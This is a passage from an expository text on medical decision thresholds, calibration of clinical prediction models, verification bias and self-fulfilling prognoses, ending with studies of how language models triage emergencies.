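For breast biopsies, radiologists have long used a threshold of 2%. Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012), in *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, tested that figure with a model in which a radiologist decides each year whether to recommend a biopsy or wait for the next year's mammogram. They used records of 48,744 mammograms to estimate how a woman's risk changes over time, then searched for the policy that gave women the most years of life after subtracting a penalty for each biopsy. The best threshold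 was 2% for women aged 42 to 75, 1% for younger women, and 3% to 5% for older ones. Older women have fewer years to gain from early treatment, so their threshold was higher even when the penalty for a biopsy was the same at every age.

Burnside and colleagues set the penalty at two weeks of life for a 40-year-old, rising with age to about 2.7 weeks at 60. The 2% threshold then implies that finding a 60-year-old's cancer now instead of waiting gains her 49 times that penalty, or roughly two and a half years of life. Anyone who thinks that estimate is too optimistic should prefer a higher threshold. The model also assumes that biopsies are always right and leaves out treatment side effects.

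The same reasoning applies to gun detection. Asking a trained reviewer to look at an image does almost no harm, so a school can justify it even when the probability of a gun is very low. Sending armed police to a child requires a much higher probability. This is why the school system's procedure had two steps.

### Why waiting raises the bar for an irreversible step

The basic formula compares intervening now with never intervening, but a doctor can often wait, look again and intervene later. According to Delaney (2021), in *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window*, waiting is valuable because the intervention can't be reversed, can still be done later and has an uncertain outcome. Economists call the ability to wait a real option, because it resembles a financial contract that lets the holder buy later without being obliged to.

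Suppose a biopsy can't reach the invented nodule. It has a 30% chance of being cancer, which is above the 25% threshold for surgery. Operating today gains 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 units on average.

Now suppose that the surgeon rescans in three months and operates only if the nodule has grown. In that time, 90% of cancers and 10% of benign nodules grow, and the delay reduces the benefit of surgery for cancer patients by a tenth. Waiting gains 0.3 × 0.9 × 2.7 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.66 units, more than three times the gain from immediate surgery. The option to wait raises the chance of cancer above which immediate surgery is better from 25% to 61%, although H and B are unchanged.

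The threshold rises less when delay loses more of the benefit. If waiting three months reduced the benefit by a third, the threshold would be 43%. If the cancer became inoperable in that time, waiting would be worthless and the threshold would return to 25%. *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* includes this danger in its account of watchful waiting, which doctors often use for slow-growing prostate cancers.

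Delaney studies people born with one working heart ventricle, who may eventually need a transplant. Transplanting too early exposes a fairly stable patient to dangerous surgery and lifelong drugs that suppress the immune system. If the doctor waits too long, the patient may be too ill to survive the operation. In Delaney's model, patients who are declining faster should join the waiting list sooner. In *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, Driffield and Smith (2007) applied option pricing to the treatment of a bulge in the body's main artery, which can burst. They recommend discharging the patient when the expected net benefit of treatment is very low, treating at once when it is high, and monitoring in between.

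Waiting also has to produce useful information, as when a second scan three months later can distinguish a scar from a growing tumour. In *Watchfully waiting*, Meyer and Rees (2012) found that greater uncertainty about how a patient's health will develop usually makes waiting more attractive, although this may not hold if the patient tends to improve. That uncertainty is about the future course of the illness, so an advisor's low confidence in a single image is not in itself a reason to wait.

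Burnside and colleagues left short-term follow-up out of their breast biopsy model. Alagoz, Chhatwal and Burnside later added follow-up mammograms as a third choice, and their model recommended fewer biopsies and fewer follow-up mammograms than radiologists did, according to *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services*. An advisor that offers only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" leaves out an option that may be better than both.

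### Net benefit

An action threshold applies to one person. To judge whether an advisor helps a whole group, one can add up its true positives and subtract its false positives, after weighting them by how much less they matter. Vickers and Elkin proposed this measure, net benefit, in 2006:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p\* / (1 − p\*)

Here n is the number of people assessed. The final fraction converts false positives into an equivalent number of true positives. At a 5% threshold it is 5/95, or 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel out one true positive.

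Suppose an advisor assesses 1,000 people and flags 100, of whom 8 have the condition and 92 do not. At a 5% threshold, 19 false positives cancel the benefit of one true positive, so the 92 false positives cancel the benefit of 92/19 = 4.8 true positives. The net benefit is 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 per 1,000 people, equivalent to finding 3.2 cases with no false positives.

That figure needs comparing with the simplest alternatives, which are to intervene on everyone and to intervene on no one. Intervening on no one always scores zero. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people have the condition, so the advisor misses two:

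| Action threshold | Follow the advisor's flags | Intervene on everyone | Intervene on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.2 | −42.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −2.2 | −100 | 0 |

(Net true positives per 1,000 people, with the same 100 people flagged in each row.)

With an action threshold of 5%, acting on the advisor's flags is better than intervening on no one or on everyone. With a threshold of 10%, acting on the flags is worse than ignoring them, because only 8% of flagged people have the condition. In general, acting on a fixed set of flags is better than doing nothing only when their positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the condition) is above the action threshold. Intervening on everyone is best if a miss is at least 450 times worse than a false alarm.

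The Ningbo hospital's pancreatic alerts had the same 8% yield after doctors reviewed them. If finding cancers is the only benefit counted, recalling all those patients makes sense when missing a pancreatic cancer is more than 11.5 times as bad as recalling someone without one. That threshold seems easy to meet if a recall means another scan and early treatment works. Whether to recall everyone is less clear if a recall means an invasive test or if early treatment helps little.

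A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so people who weigh missed cases against unnecessary interventions differently can use the same graph. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical study of men who have a raised prostate blood test, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. Using a prediction model has a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy, unless the threshold is below about 2% or 3%. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. The example counts only high-grade cancers as true positives, so finding a harmless cancer does not increase net benefit.

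They stop their curve at 20%, arguing that it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a prostate biopsy. Others disagree, and *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* evaluates a model that combines MRI findings with blood tests at thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%. Compared with a fixed rule based on the blood test and prostate size, the model avoided 44 biopsies at 25% without missing any more significant cancers. At 30% it avoided 65 but missed six more. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore avoided 21 more biopsies, six of which would have found a significant cancer. The other 15 were needless, so the higher threshold avoided 2.5 needless biopsies for each cancer it missed. A man who considers a missed cancer four times worse than a needless biopsy should prefer the 25% threshold to the 30% one.

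Net benefit can also show when predicted risks are too high or too low, which a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), cannot. The AUC measures only how well a score ranks people with the condition above people without it. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged because the ranking stays the same. But a man with a 40% risk would then hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

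### When the likeliest label gives the wrong answer

A threshold helps only if it is compared with the patient's own risk. In the hypothetical chest-pain case from Humpherys and Jones, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days was 5.6%, not the 0.1% implied by the label "reflux".

The decision to scan also depends on how many of those events scanning could prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that scanning and the treatment that follows would prevent a fifth of them, and that the scan does as much harm as a 0.1% risk of death. Scanning then makes sense if the probability of an event is above 0.1% divided by 20%, or 0.5%. The patient's 5.6% is far above this threshold and the label's 0.1% is below it, so relying on the label would reverse the decision.

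Their second example concerns BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast imaging. Category 3 means "probably benign", with a cancer risk of at most about 2%, and usually leads to monitoring. Category 4A means low suspicion, with a risk above 2% and up to 10%, and doctors generally recommend a biopsy. An AI gives one image a 70% chance of belonging in category 3 and a 30% chance of 4A.

| Category | Images out of 1,000 like this one | Cancer risk within the category | Cancers |
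|---|---|---|---|
| 3, probably benign | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| 4A, low suspicion | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 25 |

The patient's risk is 2.5%, which is above the biopsy threshold that Burnside and colleagues calculated for most women. If the AI reports only "category 3", a doctor will assume the risk is about 1%, and at most 2%. With these numbers, the risk is above 2% unless the AI is at least 80% sure of category 3.

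Reporting the AI's confidence in its top label would not be enough, because the total risk also depends on the less likely states. Humpherys and Jones give two examples in which the most likely state has a 70% probability and a 1% risk. The total risk is 1.3% if the other 30% belongs to a state with a 2% risk, but 27.7% if it belongs to a state with a 90% risk.

All these numbers are hypothetical, and the weighted sum is only as reliable as the numbers that go into it. Even a well-calibrated AI can give an individual the wrong probabilities. For example, a model that gives every patient the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

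The risk within a category can also vary between patients. If a woman's risk would be 0.5% in category 3 and 2% in category 4A, perhaps because she is young, her true risk is 0.95%. The label's 1% is almost exactly right, and the weighted sum's 2.5% is much too high. Even small errors can matter near a threshold. If each risk in the table could be off by half a percentage point, the weighted sum could be anywhere from 2% to 3%.

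Humpherys and Jones therefore do not suggest moving the image into category 4A. Their argument also does not show that patients do better when doctors receive the full probabilities. Testing that requires studies of doctors and patients.

### Who should set the cost ratio?

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a value judgement, and an advisor that recommends action has one built in whether or not anyone chose it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that evaluators should measure a language model's default balance between misses and false alarms, and that this balance should match the policy of the institution using the model.

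Patients have the strongest claim to set the threshold, because they live with the consequences of both unnecessary interventions and missed disease. Their preferences can also change it considerably. In Burnside and colleagues' model, the harm assigned to a biopsy affected the threshold more than anything except age. *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral* concludes that women's preferences should be an important part of the decision to refer them to a breast clinic, and that watchful waiting could be an acceptable alternative for some.

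Few patients can say how many times worse a miss would be than a false alarm, but Nixon and colleagues suggest asking them whether it would be bad enough to justify intervening. If the condition has probability p, intervening makes sense when a miss is more than (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm. At 20%, the doctor can ask whether leaving the disease untreated would be more than four times as bad as treating it needlessly. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a woman who has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics would make sense only if waiting were more than about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. They think it is not, so they would wait.

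This approach has limits. An unconscious patient can't answer, and software that searches 180,000 scans has to flag patients before anyone has spoken to them. Interventions can also harm people who had no say in the threshold. Unneeded antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria that can infect other people, and a boy held at gunpoint had not agreed to the threshold his school used.

Clinicians already make these judgements by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot in the lung. Clinicians know the patient and the local risks, but two doctors may weigh the same harms differently, and Delaney warns that similar patients could then receive opposite treatment. Doctors also have their own interests.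 Madanay's survey suggested, for example, that they have an incentive to go along with an AI's false alarm.

A hospital can make the ratio consistent and adjust it to its own complication rates. It also has to consider capacity, since flags are of little use if nobody can follow them up. Limited capacity is a legitimate reason to flag fewer people, but a patient should not mistake a threshold set by staffing for a medical judgement that the risk is unimportant.

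Payers also consider the cost of treatment. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* adjusts the threshold by subtracting this cost from the benefit and adding it to the harm. Suppose a sick person gains one year of healthy life from treatment and a healthy person loses about a week (0.02 years). On health alone, the threshold is 2%. If the payer values a healthy year at $100,000 and treatment costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 11.8%. A public health system with a fixed budget can defend including cost, because money spent on one patient is not available for another. It should still show the cost separately, so that a patient with an 8% chance of having the condition knows that treatment was refused because of its cost.

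The insurer's rules can also change the calculated risk, and whoever chooses which diagnoses to list does not bear the medical consequences. In Humpherys and Jones's example, a request that lists only reflux and muscle pain covers 70% of the probability. A program that rescales those two diagnoses to 100% gets a risk of 0.1% and refuses the scan. If the request also stated that the other 30% belonged to unlisted diagnoses with risks between 10% and 50%, the insurer could calculate a total risk between 3.1% and 15.1% and would approve the scan under its own 2% rule.

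Developers have the weakest claim to choose the ratio. They don't know the patient, the hospital's complication rates or what follow-up is available, and they may have a commercial reason to prefer one kind of error. But if their product shows only a flag, they have to choose a threshold for it. It seems best for developers to supply a probability and an adjustable threshold, and for hospitals to publish the default ratio they choose for the early, mostly reversible steps. Before surgery or another irreversible step, there is usually time for the patient and doctor to replace that default with the patient's own judgement. In an emergency there often isn't time, so the institution has to choose the ratio in advance and take responsibility for it.

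## Can the probability an AI states be trusted?

A hospital that biopsies patients above a 5% risk of cancer needs its AI advisor to be accurate around that threshold. Of the patients the advisor gives a 5% risk, about 5% should have cancer. The hospital can check this by comparing the advisor's probabilities for many patients with their eventual diagnoses. The harder part is finding out who had cancer, because doctors investigate the patients the advisor flags and mostly don't test the others.

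### Measuring calibration

One patient's outcome can't show whether a 10% estimate was right, so researchers group patients with similar estimates and compare the average estimate in each group with the share who had the disease. A reliability diagram plots the estimates on the horizontal axis and the observed shares on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model overestimated the risk in that group.

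The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average size of the gap between the estimates and the observed shares, with larger groups counting for more. The Brier score is the average, across patients, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). For a 10% estimate, the squared difference is 0.01 if the patient is healthy and 0.81 if the patient is ill, so a lower score is better.

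A model that gives everyone the base rate has an ECE near zero. The Brier score penalises such a model because, as Bakumenko and colleagues explain, it combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to give ill people higher estimates than healthy people. The Brier score is also "proper", meaning that no other probabilities score better on average than the true ones.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 performance measures, partly on whether a model's expected score is best when its probabilities are correct. The share of correct labels, perhaps the most familiar measure, doesn't meet this criterion at most of the thresholds that doctors use. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a calibration plot and net benefit, because good statistical performance alone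 can't show that a model improves decisions.

### Errors near the threshold

A good average can hide errors exactly where the decision is made. In this invented example, a model assesses 10,000 people and the action threshold is 5%:

| Stated risk | People | Observed risk | People with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 4% | 800 | 8% | 64 |
| 40% | 200 | 40% | 80 |

The ECE is only 0.3 percentage points because the model's probabilities are correct for 92% of the people. Correcting the middle row would barely lower the Brier score, from 0.0153 to 0.0152. But the 800 people in that row have a true risk above the threshold, and the model gives them a probability below it, so 64 people with the disease get no intervention. This error reduces the net benefit by about a quarter compared with correct probabilities.

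The grouping can hide errors too. ECE calculations often use ten groups of equal width, so everyone with a stated risk below 10% is grouped together. Suppose half of that group have a stated risk of 2% and a true risk of 4%, while the other half have a stated risk of 8% and a true risk of 6%. Both averages are 5%, so the measured gap is zero. But if the threshold for intervening is 3%, half the group would wrongly miss the intervention.

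Low-threshold decisions usually concern rare conditions, so errors in the stated probability are more likely to go unnoticed. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that classify clinical conditions and found most of the miscalibration among the minority of patients who had the condition.

It might therefore be enough to check calibration near the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a model calibrated only at the threshold can still support the best decisions. But the range to check may be wide in practice, because clinicians can disagree on the threshold. For a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%.

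Calibration across all patients can also hide errors in particular groups. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains that acting on calibrated probabilities is, on average, no worse than treating everyone or no one, but can still harm subgroups. For example, a model might give a risk of 6% to everyone in a group with equal numbers of men, whose risk is 9%, and women, whose risk is 3%. The 6% is right for the group as a whole, but if the threshold for intervening is 5%, the women would have an intervention they should not have.

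Developers can adjust a model's probabilities without retraining it by fitting a correction on data from patients held out of training, but the correction may not work on other data. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tested this with models that detect pneumonia in children. On the test data, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and ECE rose in 9 of 26 runs. A claim that a model "was calibrated" means little unless the developers specify which patients they used to fit the correction and which they used to check it.

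### When the disease is rarer than in the training data

One reason calibration fails to transfer is that base rates differ. Suppose developers build a model at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. At a new clinic, where only 1% have it, the model gives a patient a 50% risk. The correct figure is about 8%.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

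corrected odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A 50% risk is odds of 1. The old base rate of 10% is odds of 1/9, and the new one of 1% is odds of 1/99. The corrected odds are 1 × (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%.

Counting people gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill where the model was built, and 18 ill and 18 healthy patients get a score of 50%, that score is calibrated there. Those are 18% of the ill patients and 2% of the healthy ones. The new clinic has 100 ill patients and 9,900 healthy ones, so at the same rates, 18 ill and 198 healthy patients get a score of 50%. Of those 216 patients, 8.3% are ill.

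| Stated risk, from a model built at a 10% base rate | Corrected risk at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 37% | 5% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 45% |

A clinic with a 5% action threshold could therefore leave the model alone and act when the stated risk reaches 37%.

This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places and only its frequency differs. That is doubtful when a model trained on patients with symptoms is used for screening, where tumours tend to be smaller and at an earlier stage. The model would then pick out fewer than 18% of the ill people, and even the corrected 8.3% would be too high.

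The clinic also has to know its own base rate. If that rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the corrected risk is between 4.3% and 15.5%, so it could fall above or below a 5% threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* recommends calibrating the model across the whole range that the plausible base rates produce.

### How uncertain is one patient's estimate?

Calibration is measured across groups, so it doesn't tell a patient how far to rely on one estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should report the uncertainty around each person's estimate. Developers can calculate this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the training patients, rebuilding the model on each, and measuring how much one person's estimate varies.

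A model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack gave estimates that varied little when it was trained on 40,830 patients. When it was trained on 500, one patient's estimate was 24%, but the 95% interval ran from about 8% to 58%. Such intervals can also show which patients the training data represent poorly. In one study, predictions about acute care after chemotherapy were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

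Accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate itself. In another example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, which favours a biopsy, but the average across the uncertainty distribution for his risk is 4.7%, which does not. The average is the better guide because the expected gain from intervening rises linearly with the probability of disease. For the same reason, a wide interval does not change which action is best now if the average stays the same, though it does suggest that more information could be valuable before an irreversible step.

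Bootstrap intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of patients. They leave out the uncertainty from differences in method and data. Barreñada and colleagues varied both in their ovarian tumour models, and the estimates for one patient spanned 99 percentage points even with 10,000 training patients. An interval printed beside an estimate is therefore likely to be too narrow.

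Riley and colleagues also spoke to groups of patients and members of the public, who generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. In a group on Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, one member recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable that figure had been. The member thought that knowing the interval around it might have led to different treatment, and that telling patients a prediction is uncertain was "ethically mandatory". But the member accepted that some patients would not want this information, particularly if only one treatment was available.

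These were conversations rather than a survey, so they can't show how common such views are. Riley and colleagues want the uncertainty calculated for every model but do not recommend telling every patient by default. Some people find even a single percentage hard to interpret, and an interval may add anxiety. How much the interval matters also depends on the patient. If the estimated risk is 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, a frail 85-year-old might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because the risk could be as high as 10%.

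### Probabilities from language models

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on patient-facing triage, which means deciding what care someone needs and how soon. One was Jev, which its maker TypeSafe trains to return calibrated probabilities for a list of options. The other four were general-purpose language models, which the researchers asked to write down their probabilities. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to slower, more careful use.

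The main dataset was CARE-Bench, which presents reconstructed cases in stages. At each stage, the model divided its probability among four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend nonurgent care, or recommend urgent care. The main test had 135 decisions from 62 cases. Giving each action 25% would result in a score of 0.75 on this four-way version of the Brier score.

| Model | Correct action | Brier score | ECE | Urgent cases recognised (of 26) | Need for more information recognised (of 37) |
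|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53% | 0.610 | 0.226 | 22 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57% | 0.630 | 0.133 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.793 | 0.317 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT Luna | 56% | 0.667 | 0.203 | 25 | 4 |
| GPT Sol | 60% | 0.632 | 0.241 | 26 | 10 |
| Same base rates for every case | 36% | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

The method in the last row had the best ECE, even though it ignores the patient. Jev had the best Brier score but missed four urgent cases, recommending self-care in two of them. GPT Sol had a slightly worse Brier score but recognised all 26 urgent cases. A hospital that chose a model on either score alone could therefore choose badly.

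The ECE in this study also covers only the probability of each model's top choice. With four options, that probability can't be below 25%, so the ECE doesn't show whether the low probabilities that matter for a low action threshold, such as a stated 3% chance of an emergency, are accurate.

All five models usually recommended care when they should have asked for more information. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it correctly answered no in 36 of the 37 cases where it did not, but it also answered no in 54 of the other 98. In a follow-up test with two answer formats, rewording the question changed 15 of the 135 decisions in one format and 17 in the other, so the wording of a prompt can move a probability across a threshold.

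The researchers also tested the models on 453 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded by physicians. The models had to judge whether each person needed emergency care, might need it depending on missing facts, or did not need it. Jev again had the lowest Brier score, 0.299, just ahead of GPT Sol's 0.306. From CARE-Bench to HealthBench, Jev's ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.081 and GPT Sol's from 0.241 to 0.069. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. The scores on both datasets measure agreement with reference answers, not what happened to patients.

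### Missed cases that nobody looks for

To measure calibration against real outcomes, researchers need to know who had the disease, but the advisor's flags influence who gets tested. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the advisor flagged 90 of the 100 people with the disease and missed 10. Suppose doctors biopsy everyone flagged, and follow-up later reveals 4 of the 10 missed cases. The records then include 94 people with the disease, 90 of whom the advisor flagged, so its sensitivity looks like 96% instead of 90%. With no follow-up, it would look like 100%.

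The same gap distorts calibration at the low end. The true risk among the 9,415 unflagged people is 0.11%, but the recorded rate is 0.04%. An advisor that gave each of them a 0.04% risk would look perfectly calibrated while understating their risk by more than half.

This distortion is called verification bias. It was the most common source of bias in the thyroid nodule studies that *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reviewed. Usually only surgically removed nodules had a confirmed diagnosis, and surgeons are more likely to remove suspicious ones. Models trained on those patients learn from an inflated base rate of cancer, and according to the review, their published results are likely to be too optimistic for ordinary practice.

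Complete follow-up is the most direct remedy. If giving everyone the definitive test is too dangerous, researchers can follow the unflagged people for months or years and count the cases that appear. But some people drop out, and a cancer found three years later may not have existed at the time of the scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also warns that using a better test for flagged people than for unflagged people can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In its example, a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of a clot appeared later.

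When only some unflagged people have had the definitive test, statisticians can estimate how many cases the rest would contain. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
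| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 58%. After correcting for the bias, sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 91%. Without the correction, the test would appear to catch nearly all cases when it misses many.

The correction assumes that the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans resemble the other 360. If doctors chose them because they had worrying symptoms, the correction overestimates the number of missed cases. A few biopsy results can also greatly change the corrected sensitivity. If those 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, it would be 77%, with one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of 435 women who took their own samples for a cervical cancer test. The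 study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

Researchers can avoid the doubtful assumption by randomly choosing which unflagged people to check. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on an algorithm that searches medical records for breast cancer that has returned. Reviewers had read every patient's record, so the right answer was known. Over three years, the algorithm caught 63% of the recurrences. Tang and colleagues then repeatedly pretended to know the outcomes of only the flagged patients and 125 random unflagged ones.

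The average of the sensitivity estimates was within about three percentage points of the true value, but 95% of the estimates ranged from 45% to 87%. They vary this much because missed cases are rare. The published rates imply about 40 missed recurrences among some 2,370 unflagged patients, so a random sample of 125 would contain about two. Each missed recurrence found in the sample represents about 19 in the full group, so finding one instead of two raises the estimated sensitivity from 64% to 78%.

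Checking a random sample of patients is harmless if it only means reading their medical records, but a biopsy can injure them. Suppose the 10,000 people in the earlier example all have lung nodules. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged patients would include about one missed cancer. If doctors gave all 1,000 a needle biopsy, about 280 would have a collapsed lung, based on the complication rate in the VERITAS trial. For such conditions, random sampling is realistic only with a safer check, such as a repeat scan or a second radiologist, and those can miss cancers too.

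None of these remedies deals with overdiagnosis, because overdiagnosed cancers appear in the records as successes. Suppose that 30 of the advisor's 90 true positives are overdiagnosed. Its positive predictive value is then 15% for any cancer but only 10% for cancer that would have caused harm. A stated probability of 15% would be perfectly calibrated against biopsy results and still overstate the chance of harmful cancer by half. No test can identify the 30 people, because once they have been treated nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment. Researchers can estimate how many there were by comparing similar groups with and without screening over many years.

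### Predictions that change the outcome

Doctors can act on a prediction about a patient's future in ways that make it come true, whereas a biopsy does not change whether a nodule is cancer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live at least six months, and treats only those with good chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit most from it because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

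Suppose that, with radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, only 20% of the second group do. After the hospital adopts the model, the second group no longer receives radiotherapy, so its survival falls to 20% while the first group's stays at 70%. The wider gap raises the model's AUC. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would conclude that the model works well, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months.

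A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But if the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 20% and be calibrated again, which will make the harmful policy look justified.

A helpful prediction can look wrong because it leads to treatment that changes the outcome. If women with a 3% risk of breast cancer take a drug that halves it, 1.5% will develop cancer, and the original prediction will look twice as high as it should have been. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, for the simple kind of treatment rule they study, a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed anyone's chances, because either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. Stable calibration therefore does not prove that a predictive model helps patients.

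Withdrawing life support is the most serious case. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after his heart stopped. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because his death will appear to confirm it.

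According to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of severe brain injury, treatment is often withdrawn within days of admission, although doctors acknowledge that early predictions are uncertain. The review cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who initially had the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later.

An AI trained on hospital records inherits this problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether the brain would have recovered, because doctors limited treatment or the patient died of another cause. If developers label all these patients "no recovery", the model largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment. If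 developers exclude them, they test the model only on patients for whom doctors were less likely to consider stopping treatment.

Shen and colleagues took a third approach, using experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Three to five experts assessed each of the 1,429 patients. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give very different probabilities for the others. When the researchers adjusted their own model to match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts' estimates may also be wrong, since experts who share the original doctors' pessimism would reproduce it.

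Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. This made it possible to count false alarms, meaning bad signs in people who later did well:

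| Sign of a poor outcome | False alarms in the first week | False alarms by day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil and corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Severely abnormal brain waves | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |

(Each fraction is out of the patients with a good outcome who had that test.)

By day 14, none of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true share with a good outcome could still be as high as one in five. However, larger Korean and Italian studies in which withdrawal was rare or absent also found no false alarms for the recommended pairs of tests. The results support waiting and repeating the tests before an irreversible decision.

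Some bias could remain, because doctors saw the test results and could have treated patients with bad signs less actively later. The study also left out 39 patients who were taken off life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly with continued treatment, so it is less likely, but still possible, that many would have recovered.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a predictive model does harm by randomly giving some clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. If a model used in life-support decisions caused needless deaths, such a trial could detect the higher death rate, even though no single death would prove a prediction wrong. The trial would not detect mistaken predictions that doctors in both groups already make without the model.

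## How do language models weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals?

A language model that advises people whether to go to an emergency department has to balance missing emergencies against sending people needlessly, usually without being told how much weight to give each. Several groups of researchers tried to measure how models weigh the two in 2026, and four of their studies used the same set of invented patients.

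### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began a three-day test of it, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether there was a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

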